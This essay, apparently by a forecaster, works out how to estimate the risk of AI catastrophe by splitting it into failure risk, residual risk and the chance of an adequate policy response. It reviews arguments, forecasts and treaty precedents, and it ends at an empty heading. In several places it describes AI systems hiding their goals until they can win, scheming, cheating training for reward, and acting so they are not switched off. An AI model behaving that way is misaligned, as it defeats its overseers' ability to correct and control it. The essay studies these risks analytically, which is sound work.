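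The deadline and the spending threshold are arbitrary, and an agreement that took effect in January 2031 might do just as much good. But forecasters can use the definition without agreeing that the measures would work. Someone who thinks licences and inspections are useless would give about the same number for f and s, but could still agree with Nadia about how likely the United States and China are to meet the standard.

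## Estimating the risk with and without an adequate response

To estimate the failure risk and the residual risk, some forecasters argue directly from how hard alignment seems to be. Others break the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Researchers can also ask a panel of experts to estimate the risk under one set of conditions and then under another.

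### Arguing from the difficulty of alignment

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, makes the best-known case that the risk is near 100 percent if policy fails. In the title, "it" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with training, which rewards behaviour that many different motives could produce. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to want red barns, or it might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. The difference would show only when the AI became capable enough to get what it wanted in some other way. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception.

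A superintelligence with almost any such set of motives would do better without humans, who use resources it could use and might try to switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would also be able to get rid of them. Developers can make a system more capable by trial and error, but the first serious alignment failure could leave them no chance to try again, and methods that worked on weaker systems might not work on one that no longer had any reason to behave. Building a superintelligence might therefore be much easier than aligning one.

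Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. He stresses that Yudkowsky doesn't endorse any such number. Harms says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they have spent years looking for solutions and found none. Their failure is some evidence for pessimism, but outsiders can't easily weigh it, since a small group might also fail because it was looking in the wrong place. Harms himself thinks that a non-expert who reads one book and becomes as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake.

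Even someone who accepts the 99 percent shouldn't use it directly as f, because it is the risk if somebody builds superintelligence without a breakthrough, whereas f is the risk if there is no adequate response. Without an adequate response, companies might still find the breakthrough before they build superintelligence, or fail to build it at all. If there is a 20 percent chance that one of these happens, and the risk is negligible when it does, f is about 79 percent.

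Shah, who in 2019 estimated the risk at about 10 percent if longtermists did nothing more, now leads Google DeepMind's team on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, he said he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He thought the arguments he knew of showed that it was plausible, which was enough to justify working on it, but that all of them had significant holes when used to show that it was likely.

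One such argument is that developers will accidentally reward deception. Shah agreed that this could easily happen. But he expected companies to train systems by rewarding them on tasks lasting at most a week or a month, so the natural prediction was that a system would learn to cheat its way to a good score within that time. A system that tries to take over the world needs a goal with a much longer horizon. Shah didn't rule out that training on short tasks could produce such a goal. He had also looked into reported cases of models scheming, and thought most resembled role-play or a model protecting values it was arguably right to have.

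Shah also expected researchers to see many of the problems in advance and make progress on them. He acknowledged that a misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to win, so safety methods have to keep working past that point. The good behaviour of existing models didn't reassure him much, because the problems that first worried him, such as supervising a system whose reasoning people can't follow, had not yet arisen.

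Harms doesn't take much comfort from it either. He thinks that no existing model is aligned and that they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. He and Shah therefore disagree mainly about what to expect when present systems provide little evidence. Finding holes in the pessimists' argument is not enough to move from "plausible" to a low failure risk. A reader who gives that argument a 30 percent chance of being right, and puts the risk at 99 percent if it is right and 5 percent if it is wrong, gets an f of 33 percent. To get below 10 percent, the reader would have to give the argument only about a one in 20 chance.

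Companies also have a commercial motive to make AI that does what customers ask, which is another reason for a lower f. Christiano's 50 percent allowed for this motive, but Shah's account of his own employer suggests that its effect is limited. A new model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to fluency in many languages, and a change that improves safety can interfere with any of the others. Shah said that companies do care about safety but can make only a few such changes at a time, and that outsiders would do better to think of them as apathetic.

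Commercial pressure is also strongest for faults that customers notice. Shah expected developers to fix the causes of small failures instead of patching the symptoms, but he told AI Impacts in 2019 that several people would dispute this. If a system hides its goals until it can act on them, there may be no small failures to learn from. How low an estimate of f commercial pressure can justify therefore depends largely on whether hidden faults are common.

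Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is less sure either way. According to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Irving thinks companies' alignment plans might work. Irving says there is no compelling evidence yet that they will keep working once AI surpasses human level.

The difficulty of alignment also affects the residual risk, because a response such as a slowdown mainly gives researchers more time. That helps a lot if they simply haven't found the right method yet, but less if they can't tell a method that works from one that only seems to. Harms thinks they often can't. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people have argued for a decade about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right about alignment, although both are honest and human. Checking a proposal from an AI that might be lying would be harder. Shah is more hopeful because he thinks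 alignment research is similar enough to other AI research that the same AI systems can speed up both. Someone who agrees with Harms should put s well above zero for any response that ends with people building superintelligence, however strict the rules.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the question by asking how humanity might survive. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as failing to survive, and they look ahead a few thousand years. AI systems that held political power but left people largely free in their personal lives would not count, so their catastrophe is narrower than AI takeover. They describe four ways to avoid it, each with its own difficulty:

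- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. The rapid progress so far, and the money and talent behind it, make this harder to believe.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. Every country would have to agree, although each could gain by continuing.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. AI systems and people may still compete for resources and for control.
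- **Oversight.** Some powerful AI systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Small risks of failure add up over thousands of years.

Cappelen and colleagues compare these stories to four coins that humanity tosses in order, stopping at the first heads. Catastrophe requires four tails, so its probability is the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. They illustrate the calculation with five imaginary forecasters. The last column of the table leaves out the ban.

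| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk | Risk without the ban step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

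The cultural plateau fan, for example, gets 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 47.9 percent. Without the 0.7, which is the chance that no ban succeeds, the result is 68.4 percent. This is a failure risk if "adequate response" means a ban. The response probability is then 30 percent, and the residual risk is zero because a ban counts only if it protects humanity for thousands of years. A ban that collapsed after 50 years would count as a failure.

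The last column still allows for a good deal of policy, because the oversight story can include regulation, human supervisors and shutdown switches. The reference policy is therefore roughly "everything except a lasting ban". A forecaster who counts compulsory oversight as part of an adequate response has to remove the oversight step too. This raises the cultural plateau fan's failure risk only from 68 to 76 percent, but it raises the alignment fan's from 27 to 45 percent.

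Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent, because they think the strong optimist ignores the difficulties with each story. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance still needs alignment and oversight to have a combined 75 percent chance of success to keep the risk down to 5 percent. The method doesn't supply these probabilities, and it magnifies disagreements about them. The pessimist gives each story nine times the strong optimist's chance of failing, and so ends up with a risk 6,561 times as high.

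### Taking apart an estimate of 2.6 percent

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a similar chain of probabilities in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having failed to prevent the catastrophe. He put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent, and separately put the chance that people use AI to cause a comparable disaster at about 8 percent.

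| What might prevent the catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. The shutdown is a reaction by society, so it belongs in the response probability. Without it, the product is 6.5 percent. His 10 percent for the first step covers both a global ban and the possibility that the technology doesn't work. If the ban accounted for all of it, removing that step too would give 7.2 percent. His failure risk is therefore about 7 percent, nearly three times his headline figure but still low, because most of his optimism is about the technology.

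Removing a step from the chain is not quite the same as finding the risk given that the response doesn't happen. In this chain, people shut AI down only after a misaligned system has nearly done something terrible, which happens in about 5 percent of possible futures. In most of the other 95 percent, there is no shutdown because none is needed, so the probability of catastrophe given no shutdown is only 2.7 percent, close to the overall estimate of 2.6 percent. To get 6.5 percent, a forecaster has to define the response as something that could also exist in a safe world, such as governments being ready to shut AI down if near misses occur. If the chance of that readiness is 60 percent whether or not the world is safe, the formula gives 0.065 × 0.4, or 2.6 percent again. The ban in the survival stories needs the same care, since governments might never ban a technology that had stalled by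 itself.

In a reply to the review, Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of the "multiple-stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for a way of making almost anything look unlikely. The forecaster lists many steps, gives each a middling probability, doesn't fully account for what the failure of the earlier steps implies, and overlooks other routes to the same result. A chain of probabilities can also make catastrophe look likely. Harms pointed out that a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence each year, a figure chosen because it sounds modest, implies a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a century.

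Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and said he had explicitly assumed the earlier failures at each step. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes sound. Naming a fallacy doesn't show which number is wrong, so Harms's comments on particular steps are the more useful part of the reply.

Harms thought that the third step reused evidence from the second. The third step assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet several of the reasons given for optimism were that developers can train the AI in many environments or reward it for behaving well. If better alignment methods had, for illustration, a 40 percent chance of working instead of 70, the failure risk would double to 13 percent. On the shutdown step, Harms listed five things that have to go right: the AI is frightening, people notice, they act together, they win, and they then ban the technology more or less permanently.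 At 80 percent each, the chance of all five is about one in three. Using one in three instead of 60 percent raises the overall estimate from 2.6 to 4.4 percent without changing f. With both changes, the overall estimate is just under 9 percent.

Harms recommended replacing the five steps with two. The first is that people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because a warning shot (an alarming AI event short of catastrophe) stops them. The second is that things might still be fine if they do build it. This is close to separating r from f, and it resolves part of the disagreement. Harms wrote that anyone who puts the risk below 5 percent, given that someone builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's figure is 2.9 percent if a later shutdown counts as one of the ways things might be fine. Harms would count a shutdown as not building superintelligence,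 but that raises the figure only to about 3 percent, because so few of the futures in Bentham's Bulldog's chain include one. He and Yudkowsky are still very far apart, almost entirely because they disagree about alignment.

Harms also objected to using a possible ban as a reason for calm. His institute's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up, so he and his colleagues expect doom if people build superintelligence but see hope if they don't. Someone who says "we might stop, so my p(doom) is low" may agree with all of this. Their overall estimate is low because they expect the ban Harms is asking for.

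### Asking a panel the same question under different conditions

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) reached various levels of skill, and how it would change again if certain safeguards were in place.

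| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. If AI gives half of non-experts this ability, the failure risk is 1.25 percent and the residual risk is 0.4 percent. The median expert thus expected the safeguards to remove nearly all of the risk that AI added.

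The 0.3 percent baseline can be lower than both because, unlike them, it doesn't assume that AI has the capabilities in question, which most of the experts didn't expect until 2030 or later. They were wrong about at least one of these capabilities, since OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team on the virology test by April 2025. Conditional estimates can still hold after such a mistake. Experts who had said 1.5 percent if AI passed the test could keep that figure and drop the assumption that it wouldn't.

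Combining median answers can mislead. Suppose one expert thinks safeguards would cut the risk from 3 percent to zero, while two others think safeguards would have no effect and put the risk at 2 percent and 1 percent. The median risk is 2 percent without safeguards and 1 percent with them, so the panel appears to think that safeguards halve the risk, which none of its members believes. Researchers using this method to survey p(doom) would need to apply the formula to each person's answers before averaging.

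An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is terrible but nowhere near an existential catastrophe. It is also easier to think about, because epidemics have happened before and biologists know which materials a laboratory needs and roughly what screening orders for them would prevent. A panel on AI takeover would have to judge untried safeguards against a system that nobody has built. The study shows how to ask for f and s, but the large reduction its experts expected is not evidence of how much a treaty would reduce the risk of takeover.

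In February 2026, people who work on existential risk gave a much less informative kind of estimate. Before a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Most of these people had chosen their work because they thought the risks were serious, so the figures don't represent AI researchers in general.

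The question was not conditional on policy and did not mention AI, so the answers are overall estimates of the risk from all causes. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One did not count a future without humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Even if the median referred only to AI takeover, it would not determine the failure risk f. With a residual risk of 5 percent, an overall estimate of 25 percent is consistent with a failure risk of 50 percent and a 56 percent chance of an adequate response, but also with a failure risk of 90 percent and a 76 percent chance of an adequate response. Two more questions would have distinguished these views.

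### Whether the estimates mean anything

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving it from a trusted theory, or by having a good forecasting record. They think none of these justifications works for AI.

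An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no good reference class, or group of similar cases. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but these aren't evidence of whether developers will create a superintelligence or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes take the place of a reference class. Astronomers know how the frequency of asteroid impacts falls with size, so they can estimate the risk from asteroids too large for anyone to have seen strike the Earth, but no comparable theory links AI research and government to extinction.

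That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecaster with an outstanding record put it at 0.38 percent. Participants had money at stake and tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good forecasting record can't settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict, except that one of them never goes below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million predictions under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. This is a serious problem for small estimates, such as a residual risk of 1 percent.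 It matters less for the dispute over whether f is 10 or 95 percent, because an ordinary record is enough to show that someone is badly wrong about probabilities of that size. Even so, skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predictions about superintelligence.

The best reply came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked for policies that would also do good if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable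 principle for a government, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

The useful figure for deciding whether to act is the risk without action. If astronomers expected to deflect every dangerous asteroid, their overall estimate of the risk would be close to zero, but the asteroids would still need deflecting. Another reader doubted that AI has such a figure, because companies make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. This objection bears directly on f. Defining failure by an observable standard solves part of the problem, but forecasters still have to guess how much companies would do.

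Splitting the estimate removes the question of whether governments will act, which has at least some precedents in earlier treaties and laws, but it doesn't provide the missing reference class or theory for either f or s. The split helps more with f than with s, because f then depends mostly on how AI systems behave and how well companies control them, and researchers can test parts of that. To estimate s, a forecaster also has to judge how well a response that no government has yet tried would work.

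Biological risk offers an example of such testing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of Active Site's randomised trial of whether access to LLMs improved people's laboratory skills. The generalist forecasters predicted the results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, and the range of estimates narrowed considerably. Some of this change may have come from participants moving towards the group's view. Even so, the trial tested one component of the forecast and showed which group predicted it better. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a test is impossible for extinction itself.

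At most one of f and s can ever be tested directly, because an adequate response either happens or doesn't, and the test would come too late to be much use. If the United States and China miss the 2030 standard and humanity reaches 2050 without a takeover, that will be strong evidence against a failure risk of 95 percent, because survival would have been 19 times as likely if the risk were 5 percent. It will barely help distinguish a risk of 5 percent from one of 10 percent.

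## Estimating the chance that institutions respond well

The commenter who proposed splitting the estimate found the response probability (r) much harder to estimate than the failure risk. A forecaster has to predict what presidents, party leaders, company boards and voters in several countries will do over many years, often in reaction to events that haven't happened yet.

By spring 2023, the commenter had revised their estimate of r several times, based on how people and institutions behaved rather than on evidence about AI systems themselves. The world's handling of COVID-19 and the growing race between AI companies had each lowered it a good deal. Some of the reactions to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and to an article in *Time* magazine, had raised it slightly.

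### Six steps

A forecaster can make r easier to estimate by listing what has to happen. Suppose Nadia starts with the standard of licences and mutual inspections in the United States and China by the end of 2030, and adds that the agreement must last ten years. The danger of an early collapse then counts towards r instead of the residual risk. She gives the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

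| Step | Probability if all earlier steps succeed | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders recognise the danger in time | 60% | 60% |
| They want strict limits enough to accept the costs | 50% | 30% |
| The two rivals agree on terms | 50% | 15% |
| The terms cover the work that matters | 70% | 10.5% |
| Inspectors can catch serious cheating | 70% | 7.4% |
| The agreement lasts ten years | 60% | 4.4% |

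Each step has at least a 50 percent chance, yet r is only 4.4 percent. If Nadia became certain that the rivals would agree on terms, r would double to 8.8 percent. If she instead became certain that the terms would be good once the rivals agreed, r would rise only to 6.3 percent, because she already thinks that is likely.

The design step involves many decisions, including what to restrict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while people keep access to current applications. If a treaty limited only the scale of training, researchers could still look for ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

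### When multiplication makes r too low

The multiple-stage fallacy, which Harms saw in Bentham's Bulldog's low estimate of the risk, can also make a good response look unlikely. This happens when a forecaster judges each step by today's politics, even though the later steps arise only if governments have already done several difficult things.

Suppose there is an even chance that governments come to take AI seriously. Each of the six steps has a 90 percent chance of success if they do and a 30 percent chance if they don't. The chance that all six succeed is then half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.3⁶, or about 27 percent. A forecaster who considered each step by itself would put it at 60 percent, and multiplying the six estimates would give only 4.7 percent, because that calculation ignores the steps' tendency to succeed or fail together.

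The difference arises because each success is evidence that governments are serious, so the correct conditional probability rises from 60 percent for the first step to 75 percent for the second, 84 percent for the third and almost 90 percent for the last. If the risk is 95 percent when policy fails and 10 percent when it succeeds, correcting the mistake lowers the overall estimate from 91 to 72 percent.

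The order of the steps can also mislead, because an earlier step can depend on expectations about a later one. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* relays an argument that Washington can be as cautious as the dangers warrant only if China is unlikely to exploit that caution. If so, American leaders' willingness to act depends partly on whether they expect China to agree.

Dependence between agreement and good design can also lower the chance of a good response. Rivals find it easiest to agree on terms that require little of them, so a signed agreement may be a reason to expect weak terms. Nadia's 70 percent for good design would be too high if she had assumed that governments able to agree must also be competent.

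A single chain also leaves out other routes to success. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes seven strategies the United States could follow. They include developing safe superintelligence jointly with China, seeking a verifiable global halt, and suppressing other countries' AI development while leading its own. Another relies on voluntary commitments, independent evaluation and preparation for accidents.

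Suppose a treaty has a 5 percent chance of succeeding. If it fails, the United States has a 10 percent chance of regulating its own companies strictly while keeping rivals well behind. If that fails too, the leading companies have a 3 percent chance of agreeing to stop. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 17 percent. The second and third chances must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier routes failed. For example, if the treaty failed because nobody in power believed in the danger, strict domestic regulation is unlikely too.

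These routes raise r only if the standard counts them as adequate. Otherwise they lower the failure risk.

### What earlier responses suggest

COVID-19 offers evidence on whether leaders recognise a danger in time and want to act. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 31 December 2019, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Many Western governments did little until March. They then closed schools and businesses on a scale that few people had thought possible, and regulators authorised the first vaccines before the end of the year. The WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

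This record is poor on recognizing the threat but much better on willingness to make sacrifices. International rules took far longer. Countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement only in May 2025 and left the details of sharing dangerous pathogens for later. A Council of the EU review of prospects for 2026 cites a warning from the think tank Chatham House that separate American deals with individual countries could undermine the agreement.

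The comparison between the pandemic and AI is weakest on motive. No government wanted the virus to spread, whereas a government that slows its AI companies gives up money and perhaps military power. Leaders in the pandemic could also watch deaths rise and correct their mistakes before the next wave. They would have no similar measure of the danger if a misaligned AI hid its goals.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the most encouraging case, especially in its design. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Countries agreed to the protocol in September 1987, it took effect in 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. They have phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls,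 and the ozone layer is recovering.

The Montreal Protocol's first limits on CFCs were too weak, but its members tightened them as the evidence improved. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. An AI agreement could copy all of this. It could also take advantage of a similar bottleneck, since only a few companies made most CFCs and only a few factories make advanced AI chips. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while AI companies have no equally profitable substitute for more capable AI. Military leaders also didn't expect CFCs to decide a war, as they might expect of AI.

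The Baruch Plan is the obvious comparison for agreement between rivals. In June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that a United Nations authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country, and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to the inspections and the loss of its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, and the plan stalled. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

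Peter McCluskey argues in *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), on his blog Bayesian Investor, that the Baruch Plan wasn't hopelessly far from working. He thinks the arguments against an AI deal are not obviously stronger than those against a nuclear deal in the late 1940s, and that the world is further from a cold war now. But he worries about how long a nuclear deal took. The first treaty to restrict nuclear tests came in 1963, 17 years after the Baruch Plan, and an AI agreement that took as long might well come too late.

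The United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1946, so an agreement would have required the Soviet Union to stay behind. The AI race is closer. In June 2026, 49 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expected the American lead over China at the start of 2027 to be about two months on each of three measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, suggests that China might welcome an enforced tie because it is losing. In that case, the United States would be harder to persuade than China.

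Later nuclear treaties show that hostile powers can verify limits on each other for many years. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed on-site inspections. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. New START and the 1991 START treaty together provided limits for a few decades, with interruptions.

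Astral Codex Ten concludes that an AI agreement needs to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before it collapses. Verification may also be harder than for nuclear missiles, because silos are visible to satellites but counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. Plan A would therefore put nearly all chips in data centres that both sides can monitor. Its forecasters think inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. McCluskey is nervous because this calculation rests on guesses about how much computing power such a project would need. Better chips and algorithms would also reduce that amount every year, so hidden chips, unlike hidden missiles, would become more dangerous over time.

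The Iran nuclear deal shows why enforcement and duration need separate estimates. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left anyway in May 2018, under a new president, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Enforcement worked while the deal was in force, but that lasted little more than two years.

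Iran was the only party that restricted its own nuclear programme under the 2015 nuclear deal. In an AI agreement, both sides would limit their own AI development, so a country that left would also free its rival from the limits. That gives each side a reason to stay that the United States didn't have when it withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018.

Five famous cases don't give a success rate. Replacing one of them with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union joined and then secretly violated on a huge scale, would make enforcement look much worse. The cases are more useful for checking probabilities that seem extreme. Two rivals did verify an agreement under New START, so an estimate that gives them almost no chance of doing so needs to explain that case. An estimate that is nearly sure an agreement will last needs to explain why it won't end as the Iran deal did.

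### Forecasts of treaties

Metaculus users have forecast the chance of a US–China agreement on AI through several differently worded questions. One asks whether the two countries will reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development. Another, listed in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, asks whether both will be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is easier to satisfy, since it requires only that both countries sign such a treaty. Manifold's prediction market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* would take much more to satisfy, since it requires a halt with serious enforcement.

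| Event | Source | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Metaculus | June 2026 | 144 | 9% before 2029 |
| Both are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Metaculus | August 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Both sign such a treaty | Metaculus | January 2025 | 19 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035 |
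| International moratorium with enforcement | Manifold | March 2026 | 9 | 23% before 2034 |

Forecasters give signing a treaty more than twice the probability of being party to one. Governments often sign treaties they never ratify, and in the United States ratification needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. The two forecasts were also made seven months apart by small groups, which may explain some of the gap. The 23 percent for an enforced moratorium deserves even less weight because only about nine people had traded on it.

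A new international body is more likely than a treaty. In July 2026, 86 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 35 percent chance that a new international organization focused on AI safety would be established before 2029, with at least three G7 countries taking part. Such a body might have no power to stop a training run.

### Forecasts of laws and pauses

Forecasters expect some kind of national restriction on AI fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel, whose first rounds included experts, 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 1,400 members of the public. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert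 put the chance at 25 percent by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on release, because Anthropic had already released the models. Panellists who expected such a restriction to come late had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it. They also thought that companies' voluntary restraint might replace government action.

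The best-supported forecast of an American measure sets a very low bar. In late July 2026, 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21 percent chance of this happening in 2026. Under the criteria, quoted in Manifold's market of the same name, a single new safety requirement on any private developer, such as a rule that companies report accidents, would be enough if it applied because of a model's general capabilities. The odds were lower for legislation alone. In early June, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027* showed a price of 9 percent on the prediction market Polymarket.

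Questions about pauses differ just as widely. In June 2026, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a 13 percent chance that at least one of four companies would pause "any" AI training or development for safety reasons before 2027. Delaying one project for a week could count. A year earlier, 85 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5 percent chance that a company would pause all training above a certain size before 2026.

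### From a law to an adequate response

A forecast that governments will sign a treaty or pass a law covers only some of the six steps. Take the 16 percent chance that the United States and China are party to an AI treaty by 2030. Suppose 40 percent of such treaties would restrict the most dangerous work, 60 percent of those would let inspectors catch serious cheating, and 60 percent of those would last ten years. The chance of an adequate treaty is then 0.16 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 2.3 percent. Using 16 percent for r would overstate that chance about sevenfold.

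Recent diplomacy shows how large the gap can be between making a commitment and enforcing it. In November 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. President Biden and Xi made a similar declaration in 2024, affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says it was not a formal agreement.

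Forecasting questions can also lead to an underestimate of r. A question about a treaty leaves out every route that doesn't involve one, and the suspension of access to Anthropic's models shows that governments can act in ways a question's wording doesn't cover. So r can be higher than the probability of one named measure, unless the standard for an adequate response requires that measure.

*Forecasting AI Futures* includes a question on whether the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. In August 2025, 34 forecasters put the chance of an insufficient response at 78 percent. The remaining 22 percent is not an estimate of r, because the question applies only to worlds where earlier policy had already failed to prevent a disaster.

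The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign-policy experts between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report how coherent the experts expect AI governance to be in 2035, on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement. More than 80 percent gave a score below 50, and the median was 29. These scores are not probabilities, and coherent governance isn't necessarily adequate, since every country might follow the same weak rules. Governance might also be adequate without being coherent, if two countries controlled the dangerous systems while the rest of the world's laws remained inconsistent.

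Even careful forecasts of government behaviour are very uncertain. In a workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Their central forecast was 34 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. If r had the same range, a failure risk of 95 percent and a residual risk of 10 percent would give an overall estimate between 43 and 86 percent.

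### How low should r be?

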